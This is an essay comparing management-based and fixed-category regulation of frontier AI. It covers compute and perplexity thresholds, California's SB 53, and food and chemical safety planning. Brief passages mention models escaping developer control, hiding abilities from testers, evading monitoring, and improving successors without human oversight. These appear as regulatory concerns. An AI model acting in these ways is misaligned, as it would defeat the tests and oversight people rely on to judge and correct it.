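# Can management-based regulation govern frontier AI without fixed capability categories?

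## Management rules and category rules explained

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study what could go wrong in its own operations, write a plan to control those hazards, follow the plan and keep records, but lets the firm choose the controls. US agencies adopted such rules in the 1990s for chemical plants and for meat and poultry processors. Lawmakers are now extending the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Part of the appeal is that plans can change faster than statutes. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute makes roughly this argument for the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

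A category rule, by contrast, imposes duties when a system or firm falls in a class that the lawmaker fixed in advance. If the class goes out of date, or never matched the danger very well, the duties apply to the wrong systems.

Two hypothetical laws show the contrast. A licensing law forbids a company to release any model above a stated threshold without government approval. An inspector has to check only whether the model is above the threshold and whether the company has approval. A planning law sets no threshold and instead requires the company to find the hazards of its models, control them and show the regulator what it did. The inspector then has the much harder job of judging whether the company looked hard enough and whether its controls suit the hazards it found.

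Real proposals mix management rules and category rules in different amounts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before the US Congress in December 2026. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before the release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, contains no binding federal safety standards.

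### Frontier AI, compute and capability

"Frontier" is a relative term. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and noted that the list changes with each new generation. If a statute defined its scope only as "the most capable models", companies would have to guess whether it covered them, so legislators look for something they can measure.

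Most often they measure compute. To train a model, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers over and over until its outputs improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. A compute threshold is a line at some total amount of that arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sexton likens the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", unless shown otherwise, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California and New York put their line ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The number is a total and not a speed. (The Center for Strategic and International Studies, in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws, glosses FLOPs as operations per second, which would measure how fast the computers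 ran.)

Compute is an input to training, and it serves as a proxy for danger only because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. It is convenient because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls such a test self-executing because the company's own engineers and lawyers can apply it, and no official has to tell the company that the law covers it.

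A capability threshold is defined by something the finished model can do, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, so somebody has to test a model to learn whether it has crossed one. Developers already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their written plans for assessing and controlling severe risks. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie stronger security and stronger limits on release to such thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, adds that the frameworks commonly require tests during training, before release and afterwards. A capability threshold relates more directly to harm than a compute threshold does. But if the legislature writes it, it is still a fixed category, because someone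 had to name the dangerous ability in advance.

### Four ways to write a safety rule

The US pipeline safety regulator asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, how to choose among types of safety rule. In the resulting 2018 report, the chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules by two questions.

One difference between rules is whether they specify a means or an end. A rule that a factory must install a certain valve specifies a means, while a limit on its emissions specifies an end and lets the factory choose how to meet it.

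The other difference is how much of the problem a rule addresses. American car safety law consists largely of separate standards for lighting, braking, stability and so on, each aimed at one contributor to road deaths. The National Academies call such rules "micro". Fuel economy law sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet, whatever the weight and shape of individual cars. It is "macro" because it addresses the entire problem at once.

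Crossing the two questions gives four designs. The right-hand column below carries each of them over to AI.

| Design | What the firm must do | Everyday example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Take a stated step against one cause of harm | Put up a hazard sign in a set colour scheme | Make a chatbot offer a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm |
| Micro-ends | Reach a stated result on one cause of harm | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time | Keep a model's failures on a set misuse test below a limit |
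| Macro-means | Manage the whole problem through a stated process | Run a safety management programme and revise it regularly | Write and follow a safety framework |
| Macro-ends | Avoid the ultimate harm, or pay for it | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Pay for damage that a model does to third parties |

Management-based regulation is the macro-means design. It prescribes a good deal, so it is misleading to praise it, as people often do, as the opposite of prescriptive regulation. A firm under a macro-means rule may pick its own valves and tests, but it may not replace the risk analysis with something else. The label "performance-based" is also confusing, since some regulators use it for micro-ends rules and others for macro-means rules.

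Each design has a known weakness. Inspectors can check a micro-means rule easily, but the rule stays the same when a better method appears. A micro-ends rule needs a reliable measurement of the result. Macro-ends rules, such as liability, penalize a firm only after the harm, and the firm may underrate them because it expects no accident or because bankruptcy caps what it can lose. A macro-means rule can work where nobody can measure the outcome directly, but it needs government officials who can judge whether a firm's plan is any good.

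Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, use this scheme to argue for management-based regulation of AI. Their "guardrails" are the two micro designs, and their "leash" is a duty on the firm to keep monitoring and managing its own systems wherever they are used. They would also let a legislature add a narrow, prescriptive duty to a management system when the risk and the remedy are both clear, and their example is the crisis-line rule in the table.

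The choice among the four designs is separate from the choice of who must obey the rule. A legislature can attach a macro-means duty to a compute threshold, and a licensing law can have a vague, open-ended scope. So a law may impose management-based duties and still use a category rule to decide when they apply.

### Planning, acting and output

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives an older and simpler account, in which a regulator can intervene at three stages of a firm's work. To make meat safer, for example, the law could specify the equipment a meat plant uses and the steps its workers follow, which is intervention at the acting stage (technology-based regulation). At the output stage, it could limit how much Salmonella turns up in samples of the finished meat (performance-based regulation). At the planning stage, it could order the plant to work out for itself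 where contamination gets in and what to do about it (management-based regulation).

A management-based rule usually requires the plan to cover the hazards, the measures against them, procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, staff training, and a way to check whether the plan works. Some regulators approve plans in advance, while others only inspect them later. Examples include HACCP, the planning system required of many food processors, and process safety management, which applies to plants with dangerous chemicals.

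Disclosure is a borderline case, which Coglianese and Lazer classify by purpose. They treat a duty to publish information as an elementary form of management-based regulation if it aims to make managers notice and fix the harm they cause. If the aim is to inform the public, publication is the goal and the rule is not management-based. The distinction matters for AI because legislators often present frontier AI laws as transparency laws. Even under that label, a law that makes a developer write a plan and follow it requires much more than disclosure.

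Not every management-based rule includes the duty to follow the plan. The Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act makes firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals and then lets them ignore the plan. Coglianese and Lazer explain when that can work with a small model of the firm's incentives. Planning costs the firm C. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, which may be negative. The law adds an expected penalty P₁ for failing to plan and an expected penalty P₂ for planning and then failing to act. A firm that has a plan will carry it out when

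M > −P₂,

that is, when acting costs it less than the penalty for doing nothing. Before that, it will bother to plan when

E(M) − C > −P₁,

where E(M) is the payoff it expects before it has studied anything, with enforcement taken into account. If good plans tend to pay for themselves, P₁ alone is enough: once the firm has been made to look, it will act out of self-interest. The Massachusetts law rests on that hope.

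When planning costs money, penalizing firms only for failing to act on what they find can discourage them from planning. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to the firm. E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will do any study that costs less. If there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(M) drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not do the study. Coglianese and Lazer think that, most commonly, firms lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act, so the law has to enforce both. This is plausibly true of frontier AI too, since a thorough search for dangerous abilities may lead to a delayed release.

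Other writers call much the same approach enforced self-regulation, mandated self-regulation, process-based regulation, or systems-based regulation. The National Academies also place the safety case regime under macro-means. In that regime, a firm must argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Three jobs for a category

A category in a rule can determine who must comply, which hazards count, or when a stronger duty starts. California's SB 53 uses categories for all three purposes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety statute in the United States. The wording below comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA, a public archive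 of AI laws.

SB 53's coverage test includes developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A company whose model stays below that threshold has no duties under the act, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

SB 53 requires developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A developer that discovers its model can carry out mass political manipulation therefore need not plan for it under SB 53. CSIS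 notes that the European code of practice for AI models does include large-scale manipulation.

Every covered developer must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute does not supply thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so these developers must define their own in the framework and explain what mitigations they then apply. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

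SB 53 fixes the coverage test and the list of hazards in law, and leaves most of the third job to the firm. A legislature might instead keep a compute threshold for coverage but require an open-ended search for hazards, or do the reverse. Coverage looks like the hardest job to leave to firms, because a firm has to know that it must study its hazards before it studies them. Coglianese and Crum treat the question of when a leash becomes necessary as an open problem. They suggest asking whether a human who did the same task would need regulating, and what the worst outcome could be. Those are sensible questions for a legislator, but a company could dispute the answers for years.

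### What would count as success

Coglianese and Lazer call a rule effective if it advances the social goal behind it, and they set aside whether the benefit is worth the cost. An effective safety rule therefore reduces harm, such as poisonings, explosions or pollution. The number of completed plans doesn't show whether it has done so. Harm is easier to measure in food safety, since Coglianese and Lazer cite an official estimate that contaminated food caused about 76 million illnesses a year in the United States. Coglianese and Menzies, in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, warn that rules against catastrophic failures are inherently difficult to assess because such failures hardly ever happen. The same will hold for the catastrophes that SB 53 lists, which is why the record of older regimes matters so much here.

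Success also requires that firms do little to game the rule. The simplest form of gaming is paper compliance, in which a firm produces the required documents but handles its risks as before. A firm can also write an undemanding plan and follow it fully. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) objects that no frontier AI law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It also charges that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The group is campaigning for a stricter federal law, but it is right that a duty to have a plan is weaker than a duty to have an adequate one.

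Finally, the regulator must be able to handle the workload. To apply a compute threshold, an official does little more than check a number. Management plans differ from firm to firm, and the officials who review them need to understand the technology about as well as the people who wrote them. Coglianese and Menzies advise regulators to expect weaker results from management-based rules where that expertise is missing and can't be built. They give the same warning about firms that lack staff capable of doing the analysis.

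## Why fixed categories fit frontier AI badly, and what they do well

A compute threshold saves officials work only while it separates dangerous models from the rest, and by late 2026 there was good reason to doubt that it did. California and New York had set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, and some far fewer. These models included ones that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement.

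The low totals cover the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification from McCandlish cited in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but other developers keep their totals secret, so outsiders can't tell how unusual Anthropic is.

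### How a compute line drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r every year. A capability that takes C₀ operations today will then take

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

operations after t years. If r is 3, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today needs about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, the year after. The statute still has 10²⁶ in it. A developer could rebuild today's barely covered model for a ninth of the compute and owe nothing under the law.

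The threefold rate is only an assumption, but changes in the threshold offer a rough check. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 attached reporting duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Principles to Rules* that this meant systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. Anthropic called the same number a starting point when it supported California's SB 53 in 2025, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. If the lower threshold serves the same purpose in 2026 as the higher one did in 2023, the compute requirement fell tenfold in 32 months, or about 2.4-fold a year. Counting from the signing of SB 53 in September 2025, the same drop took nine months, a rate well above tenfold a year.

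| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | Line of October 2023 against Anthropic's advice of June 2026 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | Working assumption | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | Anthropic's change of advice after SB 53, rounded down | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

This estimate is crude because it treats policy judgements as measurements, and Anthropic may have thought 10²⁶ too high from the start. Still, threefold is near the bottom of the range. McCandlish also noted that AI systems are taking over more of the research on algorithms, so capability could rise faster even if training runs hardly grow.

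The formula describes one steady trend, but two other effects can put a capable model below the threshold immediately. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a large model and then 5 × 10²⁴ on a small one that learns from it. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but it falls below the threshold unless the law also counts the compute used to train the large one. It is hard to say how much distillation contributes to efficiency gains in practice. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on those gains, accepts that distillation accounts for some fraction of them in models such as Qwen and R1.

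The same comment shows that models trained with equal compute can differ in ability even without distillation. Gopher, a model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with roughly a tenth of their compute. No algorithm in the Gopher paper obviously explains this. HellaSwag is old and narrow, so the result is only weak evidence about today's models, but a tenfold gap between training recipes is as large as the gap between the European and Californian compute thresholds.

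The other effect comes from compute that a developer or user spends after training. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, generate many intermediate steps before they answer, and a user who pays for more of them often gets a better answer. A training-compute total excludes this later compute, so two customers can get quite different abilities from the same model, even though it stays on one side of the threshold.

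### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Compute measures the input to training, so an obvious remedy is to measure the resulting model. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026).

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To score it, a tester takes N tokens of text that the model has not seen and averages how surprised it was by the real ones:

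L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave the token that came next, L is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers take the measurement after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

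Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. This would be voluntary, at least at first, but it works like a category rule because the duty depends on which side of a number a model falls. It also corrects part of the drift, because a more efficient algorithm lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR's staff who thought perplexity a better basis than compute alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

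OpenAI's own numbers show that perplexity can miss progress made after pretraining. As Mowshowitz reads the graph that Pachocki published, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the change was very large. A limit set at a perplexity just better than GPT-4's would have let through nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025.

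Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's post twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses capability gained after pretraining, during reinforcement learning, when a developer sets the model tasks such as writing code and rewards good results. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the figures behind this objection. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite scale of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 pass. The other two drawbacks concern how developers would respond to a limit.

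### Models on the wrong side of the line

The line covers GPT-4.5 but misses o3, the stronger model, so it makes both kinds of error. Compute lines produce the same errors. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the scope of regulation. That is Anthropic's description, and the company has some reason to pick this example because it favours a lower line. Even without the example, Anthropic's frontier models below 10²⁶ are enough evidence for the general point.

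Lowering the threshold would cover those models, but it would also cover more mediocre ones. A firm with a wasteful training recipe may use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model, and under a 10²⁵ threshold it would owe the same duties as a firm whose model is among the best in the world. Moving the threshold in either direction reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, a legislature needs a measure that tracks danger more closely, and perplexity has so far only partly succeeded at that.

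### Training to stay under a line

Developers have several easy ways to change a model's perplexity without changing what it can do. Kaplan's second objection is that a change in training could, with almost no effort, make the loss figure look worse while the model stays just as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a company training a model never to output the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single "zebra" in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable.

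Any competent auditor would catch that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that have an innocent explanation. A company might switch to a training objective other than predicting the next token, divide text into tokens in an unusual way, or add data that worsens the score. They would want auditors to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden, so enforcing the limit would take more than a quick numerical check.

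Kaplan's third and more serious objection is that if a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that a model's behaviour departs from what people intend. Anthropic trains its models on several thousand reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks, and reports evidence that defective ones helped cause some recent incidents. A developer could therefore obey a perplexity limit and still produce a more dangerous model. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, drawing on Anthropic's reply, that companies could also spend the waiting time improving their training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, in which unused improvements pile up and capability jumps when somebody lifts or breaks the limit.

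No perplexity limit exists yet, so these are only predictions about gaming. The low compute totals for Claude don't look like gaming of the 10²⁶ threshold either. McCandlish attributes recent progress largely to better algorithms, and Anthropic is asking for a threshold that would bring more of its own models under regulation, which it would be unlikely to do if it had trained below 10²⁶ to avoid the law.

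### Inconclusive tests and unlisted hazards

Even an honest developer may be unable to tell where its model stands. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph doesn't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Scores are even harder to compare between companies, whose tokens and training data differ, although Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

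The problem is worse for capability thresholds. A test can show that a model is able to help with biological weapons, but if the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the prompt, tools or extra training that would bring it out. The wording of a threshold adds uncertainty too, since two competent experts could watch the same session and disagree about whether the help was "substantial". Kaplan proposes that developers also track how well a model can evade monitoring. A reassuring test result is less reliable when the model is good at this.

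A list of dangerous capabilities can also go out of date. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks dates from 2025. By the end of 2026, AI's growing role in AI research had become a central worry for people at the leading developers. Kaplan wants developers to measure how much AI speeds up that research and to avoid having models improve their successors without human oversight. McCandlish says regulation should take the same issue into account. Faster research is not itself a catastrophe, so it fits poorly on a list of catastrophic outcomes, but it could make every outcome on the list happen sooner.

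A regulator can use a general measure such as perplexity to judge roughly how advanced a model is, but not to work out which hazards to look for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### What a fixed line does well

Anthropic supplied the most damaging evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold, yet it still wants a compute threshold. McCandlish recommends lowering the number by a factor of ten and also considering capability and the pace of research. There are good reasons to keep some fixed thresholds.

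One advantage of fixed categories is fair notice. Under a compute threshold, a developer knows its duties before it spends money on training. Under a duty that applies to "dangerous" models, it might not learn that the law covered it until an official disagreed with its judgement. Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules in general give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce.

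A fixed threshold also treats firms alike, at least formally. Officials who only check a number can't let off a favoured company or single out an unpopular one. The equality is imperfect, because an efficient developer gets more capability under the same limit, and by McCandlish's account a 10²⁵ threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. But everyone can see that unfairness and argue about it in public. If officials judge each firm's plan separately, a rival may never learn that another company got easier terms.

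Fixed categories are also easier to enforce, because checking a number takes far less expertise than judging a plan. Checking perplexity takes an intermediate level of expertise, because detecting manipulation requires an auditor, but the auditor is still looking for departures from a defined quantity.

The strongest argument for fixed categories, though, is that a firm can't revise a threshold someone else set. Developers write the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks and can revise them when they become inconvenient. Although Larsen and colleagues give examples of cheating, they consider a perplexity limit less open to gaming than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it involves a concrete metric. They expect people would notice flagrant manipulation and could then amend the standard. On balance they support the limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing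 development. They would also want a reasonable third party to adjudicate, and Pachocki did not name one.

The failures of fixed thresholds are a reason not to rely on any one number for long, but they are not evidence that a firm's own judgement would do better. A compute threshold that misses half the dangerous models still forces developers to disclose the other half, whereas a planning duty that a firm can satisfy with a weak plan may achieve less.

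### When management rules fit better

Coglianese and Lazer, whose three stages of regulation the previous section described, also explain when a government should intervene at the planning stage. They reason that the kind of rule matters because regulators have limited budgets and firms usually know more about how their own operations cause harm. If a regulator could discover the right technology, measure every harm and judge every plan for free, it wouldn't matter which kind of rule it used. The two authors therefore ask how expensive it is for the government to measure results, and how alike the regulated firms are.

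| | Firms alike, methods stable | Firms varied or methods changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Require a technology or set a performance limit | Set a performance limit |
| **Results costly to measure** | Require a technology | Require planning and management |

Management-based regulation is most clearly justified when the government can't measure a harm well enough to limit it directly, and can't prescribe a remedy because no single remedy suits every firm or will still suit them next year.

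Regulators can sometimes measure indirectly. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, which a regulator can calculate from the fuel a plant burns, without a detector on the chimney. A compute threshold uses training compute to predict danger in a similar way, but the relationship is less stable. Chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a tonne of coal releases, while the capability a developer gets from 10²⁵ operations depends on its algorithms, its data and what it does after training. The proxy is therefore usable for a while, but somebody has to keep recalibrating it.

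Coglianese and Crum argue that AI as a whole belongs in the bottom right corner. They point out that regulation works by generalising, which requires a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI systems differ in purpose, internal design and training data, and their harms range from a car hitting a pedestrian to hiring software favouring men. They cite a catalogue of more than 1,000 AI risks. They also show how a simple prohibition can fail. Banning race as an input doesn't prevent discrimination if a model learns to discriminate through postcodes, and the ban might stop a developer from checking for the problem. They make an exception for narrow products such as AI braking systems, which can be held to the same test as any other brakes.

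That argument is persuasive for AI in general, but it needs adjusting before it applies to frontier developers. The models on Sexton's list of frontier models in May 2026 came from seven companies. These companies work in much the same way, pretraining a large model on text and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Self-driving cars, social media feeds and hiring tools illustrate the variety across the whole AI industry, but frontier developers are nearly uniform compared with the slaughterhouses, juice makers and fish processors that food safety rules cover.

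Frontier AI models still vary in how they are used. The same model may write software for a bank, tutor a child and help a chemist, and its developer will not have foreseen every use. The resulting harm is also hard to measure, because much of it would occur while other people were using the model, and the worst harms would be too rare to count. Tests of particular abilities can measure some of the risk, and where a good test exists, a performance limit may be the better rule.

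The other source of variety is time. Coglianese and Lazer count a sector as uniform only if its technology also tends to be stable, and frontier AI is far from stable. A legislature that wrote detailed rules for pretraining in 2023 would have been regulating the wrong stage at OpenAI until late 2025. If it had then switched to rules for reinforcement learning, it would have missed the rapid improvement in pretraining that followed.

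The case for management rules at the frontier therefore rests more on change than on differences between firms. Because there are so few developers and their methods are so similar, a regulator can compare their plans, see which one has the best test for a given hazard, and ask the other developers why they don't use it. An inspector of several thousand dissimilar food plants can't do this. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that flexibility can bring benefits only if the law makes firms both plan and act. The two conditions also don't settle who must comply, so a fixed coverage test may remain.

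### From principles to rules

If detailed rules are a problem mainly because they come too early, a government could begin with broad duties and make them more specific as knowledge improves, as Schuett and colleagues recommend for frontier AI. Their scale runs from principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, to rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities with a named protocol. Because the scale measures how specific a duty is, it also applies within management-based regulation, where "assess your model's hazards" is a principle and "run these six tests before release" is a rule.

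They propose that legislators start by requiring developers to follow high-level safety principles, with specific rules only where good practice is already clear. Regulators and outside reviewers would closely watch how developers interpret the principles, and the government would urgently build its own expertise. Over time the requirements would probably become more rule-based. The right level of detail can vary by requirement, so a regulator might prescribe security controls but let developers design their own tests for deception.

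Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the advice and concede that anyone who rejects them might reasonably prefer more rules from the start. Several are easy to accept: the risks are changing quickly, many safety practices are immature, and developers are best placed to invent better ones, but their incentives diverge from the public interest. The assumption that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty is also plausible, since they are a handful of very rich companies.

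Schuett and colleagues assume that the regulator has limited expertise and limited access to information, but also that it is better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. These assumptions can both be true, since judging a practice takes less knowledge than designing one. But it still takes a good deal of knowledge, and a weak regulator may accept whatever the developer proposes. In that case, the principles never become specific rules, or the rules only codify what developers already do. An agency that can't get expert staff might do more good with a crude compute threshold that it can enforce.

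In the perplexity debate, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether loss should limit development, but both have now published their loss curves, and Mowshowitz wants every frontier developer to do the same. This suggests that an early rule could usefully require regular reports of loss, training compute and capability scores on a shared test set. A legislature could pass such a rule without deciding which measure shows when a model becomes dangerous. If one measure stopped tracking the risk, the reports would help the regulator notice by showing the measures diverging, as they did for GPT-4.5 and o3.

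## How a required safety plan works, step by step

A planning rule has to break the broad duty to manage risk into steps that a firm can carry out and an inspector can check. The best-known set of steps is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army, who needed to be sure that food would not make astronauts ill. Testing the finished food couldn't give them that assurance, because a test uses up the sample and a rare contaminant is likely to be in a portion that nobody tested. Pillsbury therefore looked for the points in production where contamination could get in or survive, and controlled those. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to use HACCP.

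### Cooking a beef patty under HACCP

In a plant that makes ready-to-eat beef patties, for example, machines grind and shape the beef, a belt carries the patties through an oven, and workers then chill, pack and ship them.

The plant starts with the hazard analysis. Its staff use a flow chart, published science and the plant's own history to identify which biological, chemical or physical hazards are reasonably likely at each stage, from the loading dock to the lorry. Raw beef can carry Salmonella and dangerous strains of E. coli, and grinding spreads them from the surface through the whole patty. The grinder may also shed bits of metal. The staff list the hazards that the plan must control. Later steps deal only with hazards on this list, so a plant that overlooked metal fragments would have no reason to buy a metal detector.

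The staff then choose the critical control points, which are the stages where a control is essential to remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one such point for bacteria in the raw beef. Chilling is another, because some bacteria survive cooking as spores and multiply if the meat cools slowly. A plant can mistakenly rely on a control that comes too early. Cooking, for example, does nothing about Listeria that reaches the patties later from a dirty packing table.

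Each control point needs a critical limit, the value beyond which the control counts as having failed. A federal table for cooked patties accepts 155°F (68.3°C) at the centre for 16 seconds. It also accepts 151°F for 41 seconds or 157°F for 10. These pairs closely follow a formula,

t = 16 × 10^((155 − T)/10)

where T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and t is the time in seconds. Ten more degrees cut the required time to a tenth, because heat kills these bacteria at a rate that microbiologists have measured. A plant can still misapply the limit, for example by measuring the air in the oven while the middle of a thick patty stays cool.

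For monitoring, the plan specifies who takes the measurement, how, and how often. Suppose a worker takes the temperature of a patty from the coldest part of the belt every 30 minutes and records it. If a burner fails just after one reading, nobody will know until the next.

Suppose the two o'clock reading is 149°F. The Department of Agriculture's rule requires the plant to take corrective action: remove the cause, bring the oven back under control, prevent a repeat and keep unsafe meat off the market. If the belt carries 6,000 patties an hour and the last good reading was at half past one, 3,000 patties are suspect, and the plant must hold them until it recooks them, destroys them or shows that they are safe. A hurried manager may deal with the patties without fixing the cause, such as a faulty burner.

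Verification means checking that the whole plan works. Staff calibrate the thermometers, watch the worker take readings and go through the logs. When the plan is new, they also need evidence that its limits control the hazards. The plant must reassess the plan at least once a year, and whenever a change could affect the hazard analysis. Reviewers sometimes check only that workers followed the plan, which doesn't show whether the plan itself is any good.

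The last step is to keep records of the readings, the corrective actions and the reasoning behind the hazard analysis. Before a batch ships, someone reviews its records, preferably not the person who wrote them. An inspector can also use the records to work out what happened on a day when no inspector was present, provided the worker took the readings instead of just filling in the sheet at the end of the shift.

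### What chemical plants add

HACCP suits a process in which a product moves past one control after another. In a chemical plant, the vessels, pipes and operators affect one another, and two faults that would be harmless separately can together cause an explosion. The process safety management (PSM) standard, which the US workplace safety agency OSHA issued in 1992, therefore has fourteen parts, some with no close equivalent in HACCP.

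Its process hazard analysis requires a team that includes someone with experience of the particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis. In one common method, called HAZOP, the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow, reversed flow, and so on. The team must also consider earlier incidents, human error and failure of the controls. The firm must resolve each recommendation and repeat the analysis at least every five years. The work is slow and tedious, which makes it tempting to copy the previous analysis.

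The firm uses the analysis to write operating procedures for startup, normal operation and emergency shutdown. The procedures list the safe limits, the consequences of exceeding them and the steps for getting back within them. The firm certifies every year that the procedures are current, but workers find quicker ways to do the job, and the written procedures gradually stop matching how the work is done.

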